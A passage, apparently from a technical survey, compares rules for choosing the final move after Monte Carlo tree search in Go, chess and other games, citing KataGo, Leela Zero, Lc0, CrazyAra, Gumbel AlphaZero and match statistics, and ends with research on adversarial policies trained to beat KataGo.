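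Correlation is also hard to detect, because results that move together stay close to their own average. The expected value of s² is σ²(1 − ρ), so the measured spread shrinks as the correlation grows. D is an extreme case, since its five results agree almost perfectly and carry little more information than one.

Different move orders can lead to the same position, which creates another kind of dependence. In an ordinary tree, the program stores such a position twice and counts the same network estimate in both places. KataGo now recombines these positions and searches them once, which saves work but leaves two possible visit counts for each move. The program may have tried a move 50 times while the position it leads to has 400 visits, most of them through other move orders. KataGo's output for its main line distinguishes the two counts. Using 400 instead of 50 to calculate the bound makes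 the margin only about a third as wide.

Running the search on many processor threads can also distort the results. With too many threads, some have to search poor moves because others are already searching the good ones. KataGo's developers found that the resulting low values could bias the averages enough to make the program miss tactics or play very odd moves, and an earlier release mostly fixed the problem. An LCB rule is especially sensitive to it because a few very low results both reduce the mean and widen the margin. If B got 15 extra results of −0.5, its mean value would fall to 0.51, still above A's. But its standard deviation would rise to 0.27 and its bound would fall to 0.434, so the program would play A if A's results didn't change.

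The bound also doesn't correct for errors that the value network repeats across positions. If the network overrates every position after move B by 0.05, B's bound is 0.05 too high.

KataGo can correct some of these shared errors during the search. For each position, it compares the network's estimate with the average value of the positions below it in the search tree, assuming that the deeper search is more accurate. It groups positions by the player who made the last move, the locations of the last two moves, the pattern of stones in the 5×5 area around the last move, and a few tactical details. The program averages the errors in each group, giving more weight to positions with more visits below them, and subtracts a fraction of that average from the network's estimates for the group.

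The correction can help only if the network's errors in different positions are correlated. KataGo's methods page tentatively reports that the correction improves the search's evaluations, which is evidence of such correlation. The method can correct only errors that deeper search has exposed. It therefore misses the errors an attacker looks for, where the network makes the same mistake about a position and about everything the search finds beyond it.

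Since version 1.12.0, KataGo's analysis output has also included the network's estimate of its own uncertainty about a position. In principle, this could reveal a case like D, where the evaluations agree but the position is hard for the network to evaluate. But the same network produces the uncertainty estimate, so the estimate may be low where the evaluations are wrong.

Measuring how often true values fall below the bound requires positions whose true values are known. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) assembled a set of Go endgame puzzles with exact scores and optimal moves, obtained from a program that solves such positions perfectly. Such puzzles would allow a direct check, at least for endgames, but the special structure that makes them exactly solvable also makes them a poor guide to the middle of a game.

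Without such a check, programmers can treat z as a setting to tune by playing matches, like the exploration constant in PUCT. A z of 4 or 5 would be very cautious if results were independent, but it may be a fairly ordinary allowance for error when they are correlated. The visit floor has to handle cases where s is misleadingly small.

### Self-play, training targets and analysis

A stronger rule for choosing the final move doesn't necessarily produce better training games. When an AlphaZero-style program trains by self-play, its policy network learns to predict each move's share of the visits, and its value network learns to predict the game's result. If the program uses the LCB rule only to choose its moves, the rule changes which positions arise and who wins, but the visit shares for any given position stay the same. In the invented position, the program would play B, but the policy network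 would still learn to give A about 76%.

*KataGo Parameters* excerpts a 2019 discussion on Leela Zero's GitHub site in which KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, wrote that LCB was not "a clear benefit for training" in KataGo and that the variant he called LCBMoves perhaps made training worse. He had already confirmed that LCB made the same versions of the program considerably stronger in play.

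The excerpt gives no reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that self-play needs variety. KataGo's methods page describes how a search that keeps undervaluing a tactic can fill the training data with games that reinforce the mistake, until the policy network gives the right move a probability close to zero. In some positions with such a blind spot, an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% or 0.008%. To counter this, KataGo adds random noise to the policy at the root during self-play and flattens the probabilities slightly. Penalising uncertain moves in the final choice works against these measures, because a surprising move usually has few visits when the search first finds it.

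Visit shares are a poor training target, however, when the search has just refuted its leading move. KataGo records a position more often when the search's target differs greatly from the policy network's prediction. In the invented position, the visit shares are almost the same as the network's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference, is only about 0.002, compared with about 1.4 for a target that put all its weight on B. With the ordinary target, KataGo would therefore record the position about as often as a routine one, although the search has changed its preferred move. Putting all the weight on the LCB winner would record the change, but it would also discard what the search learned about the other moves and train the network to be confident in the wrong move whenever the LCB choice was wrong.

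Leela Zero appears to have used the rule in self-play too. According to its release notes, version 0.17 disables its new passing heuristics in self-play, but the notes list no such exception for the lower confidence bounds.

Users studying a position want to compare several moves, so KataGo by default searches a much wider variety of moves in analysis than in a match. This spreads visits more evenly, and moves that a match search would neglect can pass a visit floor. The move that looks best in analysis may therefore differ from the one the program would play, even with the same network and the same final rule. When the board is symmetrical, KataGo searches only one of each set of equivalent moves and copies its statistics to the others. Several moves can then show identical visits and values, although the program has gathered the evidence only once.

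## Measured effect on playing strength in Go

A developer can measure how much the LCB rule adds to playing strength by matching a program against a copy that uses the same network and the same number of visits per move but a different rule for choosing the final move. If the search also differed, the developer couldn't tell which change had decided the match. The method in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* changes both the search and the final choice. At the root it uses Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations into rounds and drops the weaker half of the moves after each round, and it plays the move that is left. A win over AlphaZero's method would therefore not show how much the final choice contributed.

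Suppose a Go program with the LCB rule wins 220 of 400 games, or 55%, against an otherwise identical copy without it. A score of p corresponds to a lead of 400 · log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) Elo points, or about 35 in this case. The standard error of the score is √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 60%, or +1 to +70 Elo. The rule probably helps, but the gain could be negligible or twice as large as measured.

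### Designing a fair match

Near an even score, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo, and the 95% confidence interval after n games is roughly ±680/√n Elo. A 400-game match gives ±34 Elo, and narrowing the interval to ±10 Elo takes about 4,600 games.

The difference between two gains is even harder to measure. Wu played three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF, a Go program from Facebook, each with different search limits. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games, for leads of 69, 81 and 96 Elo, each with a margin of error of about 36. The highest and lowest leads differ by 27 Elo, but the margin of error on that difference is about 52, so the search limits may have made no difference. The same problem arises in testing whether the LCB rule helps more in long searches than in short ones. Measuring that difference to within 30 Elo takes about 1,000 games at each search length.

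These intervals assume that the games are independent. Two deterministic copies would keep repeating the same game, so 400 games would give no more information than one. In a larger set of games against Leela Zero and ELF, Wu had the programs choose their first 20 moves at a temperature of 0.2 to vary the openings. In a test of the LCB rule, random early moves also reduce the difference between the copies, because the rule doesn't fully control those moves. A developer can avoid this by starting from a varied set of opening positions and playing each one twice with colours swapped.

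Programs limited to the same number of visits can also do different amounts of work. A program that keeps its search tree counts visits left over from earlier turns, and the LCB rule often picks a move with fewer of them. In the invented position from the earlier sections, A has 1,000 visits and B has 300. If 60% of the visits beneath either move went to the opponent's actual reply, the program keeps 600 visits after A and 180 after B. To reach 1,320 visits on its next turn, it needs 720 new passes after A and 1,140 after B. A match at equal time counts this extra work against the LCB copy, but a match at equal visits does not. The effect should be small if the rules seldom disagree.

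Tuning z, the number of standard errors that the rule subtracts, also biases the measured gain upward. If a developer tries ten values of z in matches of 400 games each, the best will typically appear to gain about 27 Elo even if none has any effect. The chosen value therefore needs to be tested again in a new match.

### Mango

The oldest test is in Chaslot's thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), which compared the four classical rules in the Go program Mango. Chaslot found no significant difference between them when Mango ran enough simulations per move. With less than about a second per move, the highest-value rule was significantly weaker than the others.

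Chaslot does not report scores, confidence intervals or the number of games for these comparisons, so "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest gain. If one rule really won 55% of games against another, a 400-game match would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level only about half the time.

There is also a reason to expect little difference between the rules in a program like Mango, which used UCT to guide its search. Once the search settles, the moves have roughly equal UCT scores. The most-visited move has the smallest exploration bonus, so it must have the highest mean value to match the others' scores. It therefore also has the highest lower bound, and all four rules choose it.

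Even when the search hasn't settled, the heavy penalty from Chaslot's constant of 4 keeps the secure-child rule choosing much like the most-visited rule. In a short search, the highest-value rule is more likely to choose a move that looks good only by luck, which fits the weakness Chaslot found.

Mango's results support penalizing uncertainty rather than choosing moves by mean value alone in very short searches, but they don't show that the LCB rule beats the most-visited rule. Mango judged positions by playing games out and had no neural network, so its results are a poor guide to the size of any gain in current programs, which search with PUCT and a trained policy.

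### Leela Zero and KataGo

Leela Zero's release notes for version 0.17 give no match result for the LCB rule. That release also changed the formula that steers the search and sped up the program, so a match between versions 0.16 and 0.17 would not isolate the rule's effect on playing strength.

Wu's tests of KataGo against Leela Zero and ELF don't measure the effect of lower-confidence-bound move selection on playing strength, because both sides used it. The final ratings, based on about 21,000 games, compare the networks. Each side searched 1,600 visits per move with multithreading off. Wu says he used the rule to improve match strength, and he cites experiments that Jonathan Roy posted on Leela Zero's GitHub site in 2019.

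The only Elo figure for the rule in KataGo comes from the program's developer, lightvector, in a 2019 GitHub discussion that a forum user excerpted in *KataGo Parameters*. He wrote that he had verified that "LCB easily adds +100 Elo or more at similar numbers of visits". The excerpt doesn't give the visit count, number of games or confidence interval, but noise is unlikely to explain a lead this large in any serious match. If he had played 100 games and won 64, the confidence interval would run from about +32 to +176 Elo.

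A gain of 100 Elo would be large for a change that takes almost no computing time. Between mid-January and early February 2020, KataGo's developer released three new networks, about a week apart. In the release notes, which begin with *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, the developer estimated each network to be 100 to 120 Elo stronger than the one before. By those estimates, the rule was worth about a week of training at that stage of the project.

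A lead of 100 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 64%. Suppose a program makes 110 moves in a game and the two rules disagree on 5% of them, which is five or six moves. Each disagreement would then have to raise the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points on average, or 0.05 on the scale from −1 to +1. B's mean value in the invented position is 0.06 higher than A's, so several disagreements like that one in each game could produce the gain. If the rules disagreed only once a game, that choice would have to add 14 percentage points. There seems to be no public count of how often the rules disagree in real games.

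The gain may be smaller against other opponents than in self-play. Two copies of a program share strengths and weaknesses, so a small difference between them can decide many games. Against a different program, other differences decide more of the results.

The forum contributor recalls higher ratings in internal tests but gives no figures and is probably referring to the developer's tests, so the recollection is weak evidence and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

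KataGo's release notes from January to April 2020 estimate the Elo gains from new networks and from a change to the search formula, but not from the LCB rule. Where they state a margin, it is usually 25 or 30 points. The slight gain from the smoother form of the rule in version 1.12.0 is relative to KataGo's earlier LCB rule, so it doesn't show the advantage over playing the most visited move.

Nobody appears to have published an isolated test of the rule in a current Go program in 2025, 2026 or the years just before. Since 2019, KataGo's developers have trained much stronger networks, changed how exploration grows with the length of the search, merged positions that arise by different move orders and revised the rule itself. KataGo still searches with a policy network and a value network, so the direction of the 2019 result probably still holds, but the figure of 100 Elo comes from a program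 that few people now use.

### Where the gain should be largest

The most-visited rule can choose the wrong move when the search finds a refutation late, as in the invented position. With PUCT, it can also choose the wrong move when nothing has changed for thousands of search passes.

Take two moves, E and F, with settled mean values of 0.50 and 0.52. The policy network gives E a probability of 0.6 and F only 0.1, and spreads the rest over moves so bad that the search hardly visits them. Results for both moves have a standard deviation of 0.15. With c at 2 and z at 5, a settled search gives approximately these figures:

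| Total visits | Visits to E | Visits to F | Most-visited rule | LCB rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 326 | 74 | E | E |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 | E | F |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | tie | F |
| 40,000 | 11,200 | 28,800 | F | F |

At 1,600 visits, both moves have a PUCT score of 0.54, which includes a bonus of 0.04 for E and 0.02 for F. F has the higher value, but E still has more visits because the policy network gives it a higher prior. F overtakes E only after about 10,000 visits, while the LCB rule switches to F after about 1,200.

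In this example, the rule helps only between those two points. In a shorter search, the margin on F is too wide for the rule to choose it, and in a longer one both rules choose F. Across many positions, with different gaps and probabilities, the gain should therefore start small, rise with the number of visits and eventually shrink. Late refutations add to the gain at any search length.

These limits depend on the search settings. If the developer doubles c to 4 to make the program explore more, F needs about 40,000 total visits to overtake E, while the LCB rule switches to F at about 1,900. The rules then disagree over a much wider range, so a program that explores heavily should gain more from the LCB rule. A fair comparison would therefore tune c separately for each rule, because a value that suits the most-visited rule may be too low for the LCB rule, which can still select the better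 move after heavier exploration.

A better policy network has the opposite effect. If it gave E a probability of 0.4 and F 0.3, F would have as many visits as E after only 400 passes, and both rules would soon choose the same move. A better value network should make the LCB rule more useful, because F's lead of 0.02 is then more likely to be real. If the network overrates the positions after F by 0.03, E is the better move, and at 1,600 visits the LCB rule wrongly chooses F while the most-visited rule chooses E. Training usually improves both networks together, so stronger versions of KataGo could gain either more or less from the LCB rule than the 2019 versions did.

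The measurements barely test any of this. Mango's results at longer thinking times fit the expectation that the rules agree in a settled UCT search. Lightvector reports a figure for two copies with "similar numbers of visits" but doesn't give the number, so the figure can't be placed on a curve of effect against visits. A developer would have to repeat the match at, say, 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600 visits, with a thousand games or more at each, to trace that curve.

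KataGo's notes do describe how the effect of another search change depends on search length. In version 1.3, released in January 2020, the developer increased exploration in long searches because the program had been exploring too little. He reported that the difference began to matter at about 3,000 new passes per move, or 6,000 visits including those carried over, so a test at only 1,000 visits would have found almost nothing. At about 20,000 visits, he thought the change might be worth close to 100 Elo. A few days later he reduced the new setting from 0.6 to 0.4 based on a few thousand games, and expected the program to be slightly stronger.

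That change is also relevant to the 2019 figure for the LCB rule. More exploration in long searches should widen the range in which the two rules disagree, as doubling c did for E and F. The LCB rule may therefore add more playing strength in long searches than it did before version 1.3, but no published match has tested this.

### Solved endgames

Husna and Müller measured how often KataGo played a correct move in endgame puzzles for which a solver had found every winning move. Unlike match results, this measure does not depend on the strength of an opponent. They ran KataGo version 1.12.4 with a strong network and a weak one, both without search and with 100 visits, and averaged the results of five runs. In the original puzzles, White plays first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so one mistake can lose the game.

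| Positions | Number | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits | Weak network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 43.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% | 40.9% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| Smaller versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

The modified puzzles have the same local endgame values as the originals, but safe stones separate the contested areas more clearly. The positions in the third row arose as the solver played winning moves from nine of the modified puzzles. Many positions in the last two rows have four to ten winning moves, which makes them much easier. They are also less useful for comparing final rules, because two rules can choose different moves and both be right.

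Husna and Müller varied the network and the number of visits but not the rule for choosing the final move, so their success rates don't show whether the LCB rule finds more correct moves. The network had a large effect. With 102,400 visits, the weak network solved only about 60% of the original and modified puzzles, fewer than the strong network solved with 100.

The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search grew towards 102,400 visits. In matches against the solver at 500 visits a move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games starting from the third group of positions.

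Two of the puzzles show mistakes that a new rule for choosing the final move would be unlikely to fix. In C.3, an original puzzle, only one move wins. KataGo suggested three different losing moves in different searches, and after 25,600 visits almost all of its visits were going to one of them. With a visit floor of 10%, the LCB rule would probably have only that move to choose from. The estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including the winning one.

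In the modified version of puzzle C.11, four moves win. After 1,600 visits KataGo began to choose one of them, but that move's value fell as the search went deeper, and KataGo switched to a losing move. The lower confidence bounds of the losing moves stayed high throughout. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo can't distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones in this position. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty doesn't help, because the search has examined the losing moves thoroughly and still overrates them.

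The same puzzles could still be used to test the rule with little compute. A researcher would save the visit counts, mean values and bounds at the end of each search, apply both rules to the same data and check the chosen moves against the solver. This removes random differences between searches, and only positions where exactly one rule is right affect the comparison.

The existing set is probably too easy for such a test with the strong network. At 100 visits, that network made only about 14 mistakes in 541 positions, 11 of them in the 44 original and modified puzzles. Even if a change of rule corrected ten of those mistakes and introduced four new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time between two equally good rules. The weak network made about 55 mistakes at 100 visits, so a difference could show up more easily, but its searches are weaker evidence about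 the programs that people use.

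## Final-move rules in chess, Lines of Action and other games

In Go, a weak move usually loses a few points and leaves a long game to play, but in chess one oversight can allow checkmate. Lines of Action, played on an 8×8 board, can end just as suddenly. Each piece moves exactly as many squares as there are pieces on its line of movement, and the first player to connect all their pieces wins. In such games, a move's true value can depend on a single sequence of moves, which the search may find late or miss.

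*Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver* (Winands, Björnsson and Saito, 2008) describes a position in which ordinary MCTS, after five seconds, chose a capture that won 67.2% of its playouts but let the opponent force a win within eight moves, counting both sides. Another move won only 48.2% of its playouts but forced a win in seven. With so large a gap, the most-visited, highest-value and LCB rules would almost certainly all have chosen the losing capture. The program needed a minute to find the winning move, so fixing the error required changing the search rather than the final-move rule.

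### Proven wins and losses

Winands and colleagues introduced MCTS-Solver, which adds proven wins and losses to Monte Carlo tree search. When the search reaches a finished game, the program marks that position as won or lost and passes the result up the tree. A position is a proven win if at least one move wins, and a proven loss only if every move loses. With this addition, the program proved the win in the example in less than a second.

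A proof changes a position's value immediately but not its visit count. If the search proves that the root move with the most visits loses, the most-visited rule still selects it unless the programmer excludes proven losses. Proofs deeper in the tree can also quickly raise or lower a root move's value, and its visit count then lags behind, as it does after a late refutation.

Winands and colleagues chose the final move by the secure-child formula, v + A/√n, with A set to 1. Chaslot's thesis also has the plus sign, but in the Lines of Action program it seems to be deliberate. A later paper, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Lines of Action* (Winands, Björnsson and Saito, 2010), explains that if two moves have the same value, the program should prefer the one it has explored less, because either the heavily explored move has been getting worse or the other has been getting better.

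This "secure child" is therefore an upper confidence bound, so the program's success is not evidence for the LCB rule. The plus sign in Chaslot's thesis is also less clearly a misprint than it seemed.

The argument about rising and falling values fits a case like moves A and B in the invented position, where A had just been refuted, but it doesn't account for luck. In that position, the formula gives B a score of 0.62 and D, which has only five visits, a score of 1.05. With a minus sign instead of a plus sign, B would come first at 0.50 and D last at 0.15.

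The plus sign probably does little harm in most positions. In a settled UCT search like Mango's, every move has roughly the same v + K/√n, where K is UCT's exploration constant multiplied by √(ln N). This is why the final rules tend to agree in such a search, and if K is greater than 1, it also means that the most visited move has the highest v + 1/√n. The later program ran about 4,700 playouts a second in one test, and at that speed K is greater than 1 after a five-second search if the exploration constant is above about 0.32. The sign then matters mainly when values have changed recently, which is when Winands and colleagues wanted the rule to affect the choice of move.

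Neither paper measures whether the final-move rule helped. In 2008 the program with the solver scored 65% against ordinary MCTS over 1,000 games, a lead of about 105 Elo, but the two programs differed in their search as well as their final-move rule. In 2010, with better playouts on both sides, the program with the solver scored 54% over 2,000 games against the one without it, a lead of about 27 Elo. The 2008 paper asserts that the choice of final-move rule matters with a solver, and the 2010 paper weakens this to "somewhat".

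### Playing a proven win

In *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Kowalski, Doe and colleagues (2023) studied one part of the final move choice separately. Their program keeps a proof number for each position, which is the smallest number of unresolved positions it must still show to be wins to prove that the position is a win. After searching, it plays a proven winning move if there is one, and otherwise the most visited move.

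The experiments tested the rule in two sizes of Lines of Action and in MiniShogi, Knightthrough and Awari. MiniShogi is shogi, or Japanese chess, on a 5×5 board. In Knightthrough, players race chess knights across the board, and in Awari they sow and capture counters. Each version of the program played 1,000 games against ordinary MCTS at one second per move. The table gives the program's score with and without the rule.

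| Game | Solver off, without rule | Solver off, with rule | Solver on, without rule | Solver on, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Action, 7×7 | 49.8% | 46.0% | 61.0% | 65.6% |
| Lines of Action, 8×8 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| MiniShogi | 31.3% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 53.2% |
| Knightthrough | 43.1% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| Awari | 34.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 38.0% |

The scores in the first column are below 50% because the program spends time calculating proof numbers it doesn't use. With the solver on, it also uses the proofs to skip parts of the tree it has already resolved. The margin of error on the difference between two scores is about four percentage points, so the gains in MiniShogi are clear in both cases, but the gain in Knightthrough is clear only with the solver off.

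MiniShogi had by far the shortest searches, with an average of 574 simulations over the first half of a game, compared with about 16,800 in full-size Lines of Action. In a search that short, a move that turns out to win has little time to overtake the most-visited move. Kowalski and colleagues also varied the time limit from an eighth of a second to four seconds. In MiniShogi, versions with the rule performed about equally well at every limit, while a version without it did badly at short limits and caught up from one second onwards. Search length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gain in Knightthrough was nine points with about 15,400 simulations over the first half of a game.

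Three of the 20 comparisons in the full experiment, all in Lines of Action, showed small losses from the rule that were significant in one-sided tests. Playing a proven win shouldn't lose a game if the program can find the proof again on its next turn. With so many comparisons, the losses are more likely to be due to chance than to the rule.

These experiments test the final rule separately from the search, but they involve proven results rather than statistical margins. They show that the most-visited rule can pass up a win that the search has already found. An LCB program has the same problem if it treats a proven win as an ordinary result to average. It should play any proven win first, exclude proven losses, and compare lower bounds only among the remaining moves.

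### Draws

The rule helped little in Awari, partly because many Awari games end in draws. A proof number for a win doesn't distinguish a draw from a loss. Kowalski and colleagues therefore added a second set of proof numbers, for proving that a player can at least draw, and a rule for using them at the end of the search. If the position's average score is below a threshold called the contempt factor, the program plays a proven draw. Otherwise it plays on.

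A threshold of about zero worked best, which means taking the draw when the position looks worse than even. It raised the score by 3.6 points in one version of the program and 6.3 in another, compared with ignoring proven draws. The smaller gain is within the margin of error.

The LCB rule can decide differently in the same situation. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, so all its results and its bound are 0. Another move leads to sharp play, winning 55% of its playouts and losing 45%, for a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of nearly 1. With z at 5, the second move's bound stays below zero until it has about 2,500 visits, so until then the program takes the draw even though playing on is probably better. With a contempt factor of zero, the program would play on if the position's average score were positive.

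Here the LCB rule treats risk as uncertainty about a move's value. The results vary because the game could go either way, and more visits would narrow the margin without reducing that variation. Programs that use a value network have less of this problem, because the network returns an expected result instead of a win or a loss. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and in the simplest case subtracts the chance of a loss from the chance of a win to get a single value for the search. A sharp position with equal chances of a win and a loss therefore contributes about 0, as does a dead draw.

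### Leela Chess Zero

Lc0 is an adaptation of Leela Zero for chess, but it plays the most visited move. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes several departures from AlphaZero, including different provisional values for untried moves and a different way of running passes in parallel, but the final choice is the same as AlphaZero's. An Lc0 FAQ gives the same rule and mentions options for picking less visited moves to add variety.

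Choosing the move with the most visits can delay the switch to a better move. In the forum thread *LC0 and MultiPV*, gordonr described a test position in which Lc0 took about six minutes to settle on the key move. When gordonr made the program display its five best moves, the key move already had the best score after about three minutes. Another user explained that Lc0 chooses the move with the most visits. This would explain the timing if the previous top move received nearly all the visits in the first three minutes and the key move received nearly all of them after that.

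In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller found similar delays in positions where the correct move is known. They tested Lc0 on chess endgames with three or four pieces, for which databases list the result of every move under perfect play. In one position with a king and a pawn on each side, advancing the pawn to d4 wins and a king move only draws. The network rated the position after the king move slightly higher. At about 2,200 simulations the search found the win and the value of d4 jumped, but Lc0 did not play d4 until about 2,700.

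An LCB rule would probably have switched sooner, though not necessarily at once, because a sudden run of good results raises a move's mean value but also widens the spread of its results. In an invented version of the case, the drawing move has 1,200 visits and a mean value of 0.12, and the winning move has 900 visits and a mean of 0.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every further pass goes to the winning move and returns 0.9. The highest-value rule switches after about 24 passes, the LCB rule, with z at 5, after about 45, and the most-visited rule after 301.

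In another endgame, with a white king and pawn against a king and rook, the delay was longer. A drawing king move had the highest value for the first 6,000 simulations, so selecting by either visits or value would have missed the win. After that, the value of one of the winning moves kept improving, but Lc0 didn't choose a winning move until about 12,000 simulations. An LCB rule might have chosen the improving move between those two points, depending on how far its value had moved ahead.

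Haque and colleagues picked these positions because they were interesting, and such errors were rare. With a strong network and 400 simulations, Lc0 made 714 mistakes in about 20.7 million positions, or one in 29,000. Even a perfect final-move rule could therefore improve play very little in these simple endgames. Positions with more pieces leave more room for mistakes, but the databases only cover positions with few pieces.

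### CrazyAra's compromise

CrazyAra plays chess and its variants, mainly crazyhouse, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. It chooses its final move using visit counts and mean values, without a confidence bound. An earlier version used a weighted sum of each move's visit share and value. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021), in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, replaced the sum with a more cautious rule that compares only the two most visited moves.

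Call the most visited move α and the runner-up β, with visit shares π and mean values Q. If β has the higher mean value, the program raises its share to

π(β) + w · (Q(β) − Q(α)) · π(α)

with w set to 2. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. In the invented A/B/C position, this raises B's share from 0.227 to 0.318 before rescaling, far short of A's 0.758. At temperature zero, the program still plays A.

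β can win only if its lead in value is greater than (1 − r)/2, where r is its visit count divided by α's. B has 30% of A's visits, so it would need a lead of 0.35 instead of 0.06. A runner-up with 90% of the leader's visits needs only 0.05. The rule therefore matters mainly when the visit counts are close or the leader's value suddenly collapses. It uses only the ratio of visits, not their number, so a runner-up with two visits can win if its value is more than half a point higher. The LCB rule would usually require more evidence in that case and less for B.

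Czech and colleagues tested the value-based final choice separately from their other changes at five seconds per move, which in crazyhouse allowed searches of 100,000 to 800,000 positions. They report that each change appeared to help in both chess and crazyhouse, but they don't give a figure for this one. In crazyhouse, it gained less than searching a graph that merges repeated positions (about 110 Elo) or occasional random exploration (about 100 Elo). In chess, all the changes together gained about 69 Elo, more than any one of them alone. This test is the closest published parallel to the Go result because it isolates a value-based final choice in a program with a policy network, but the gain could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

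### Very short searches

None of these rules works well when the program can examine only a few moves. Full-size Go has up to 362 legal moves, and with two simulations the program can try at most two of them. To calculate a lower confidence bound for a move, the program needs at least two results from which to estimate their spread. Gumbel AlphaZero, the method in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, addresses the problem by planning the visits so that the final comparison is fair.

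The program first scores each move by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the move's policy probability. Taking the highest-scoring moves is equivalent to sampling moves from the policy without replacement. Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among the selected moves, halving the number of moves after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations. Each remaining move gets about three visits in the first round, then six, 12 and 25, so the last two moves end with about 46 each.

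At each cut, and for the final choice, the program compares

g + log P + (50 + n_max) · q

where g is the same random number as before, P is the policy probability, q is the estimated value and n_max is the visit count of the most visited move. With 46 visits, the value counts 96 times. A lead of 0.05 in q is then enough to outweigh a policy probability 120 times lower. In a shorter search the value counts for less and the policy for more.

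The two finalists have equal visits by design, so visit counts can't separate them. Subtracting a confidence margin would rarely change the choice, because the margins would be about equally wide unless one move's results varied much more.

A small example in the paper shows why the random draw matters. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling one move from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A program that uses its two simulations on the two most likely moves never tries the good one and gets 0. Drawing two moves without replacement includes the good move about 49% of the time. The paper proves that its method does at least as well as the policy on average if the values are correct.

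According to the abstract of *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, the method matches the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari video games, and improves on them significantly with few simulations. In the 9×9 Go experiments, programs trained with 2 to 200 simulations per move but played their evaluation games with 800. Those results therefore mainly measure how much a program learns from short searches, not how well it chooses a move once a search ends.

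Later studies have the same limitation because they compare whole learning systems. *MiniZero* (2023) compares the Gumbel methods with AlphaZero and MuZero in games including Go and Othello. It explains that Gumbel programs can't train their policy on visit shares because they try so few moves. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares Gumbel agents with ordinary AlphaZero in chess and 9×9 Go at several search lengths.

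Sequential Halving also requires the number of simulations to be set in advance, which is awkward for a program playing on a clock. Sagers, Winands and Soemers (2024), in *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, propose a version that can stop at any time. The LCB rule does not have this restriction, because a program can apply it to the simulations it has completed when time runs out.

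## How the final choice can help or hinder an attacker

An attacker can beat a particular Go program without playing Go well, by steering the program into positions it misjudges. When the program's search has partly uncovered such a trap, the final move-selection rule determines whether the program plays into it. The rule also affects how well the attacker can predict the program's moves.

### Training against a frozen victim

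In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to beat KataGo. They call the attacking program the adversary and its opponent the victim. In a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass. It can run the victim's network on any position but can't read the network's weights. The victim doesn't learn during the attack.

An attacker's problem is much easier when the victim's behaviour is fixed. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, fixing one player's behaviour turns a two-player game into a single-player problem in which the victim's replies are part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then look for the best way to play against that victim. The rule that picks the move after the search is part of the fixed behaviour, so if the operator changes that rule, the attacker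 faces a somewhat different environment.

The adversary plays against the victim but learns only from its own turns, because its task is to exploit the victim rather than copy it. It starts with random weights and loses almost every game at first, which can stall the training. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style chess program but not later versions, probably because it never won a game against them that it could learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this by starting the adversary against weak early versions of KataGo and moving it to a stronger network whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, they raised the victim's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

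### Predicting the victim's moves

During a game, the adversary runs its own tree search. A program that trains by self-play can use its own policy network to predict both sides' moves, but an adversary that did so would be predicting what it would play in the victim's position rather than what the victim would play. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search handles the victim's turns.

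In A-MCTS-S (S for "sample"), the adversary draws the victim's move at random from the victim's policy network. This takes little compute and accurately models a victim that plays without search. In A-MCTS-R (R for "recursive"), the adversary runs a new search on the victim's behalf at each of the victim's turns. This is far more accurate against a victim that searches, but it takes much more compute because the visit counts of the two searches multiply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the simulated victim, one move takes roughly 2.5 million network passes.

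A-MCTS-S doesn't use the victim's final rule, because it computes no visit counts or bounds for the victim. A-MCTS-R simulates the victim's searches, and each one has to end in a move, so the adversary needs a final rule for the victim too. Wang and colleagues say the simulation is accurate when it uses the same number of visits and other settings as the victim, and the final rule is one of those settings. They describe the final choice as a random draw weighted by visits and don't discuss the LCB rule. But they refer readers to KataGo's code, which offers that rule, so it is unclear which rule their victims used.

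The selection rule also affects training under both methods, because the real victim uses it in every game. An A-MCTS-S adversary can therefore learn that certain positions go well for it without modelling the victim's move choice that makes them do so.

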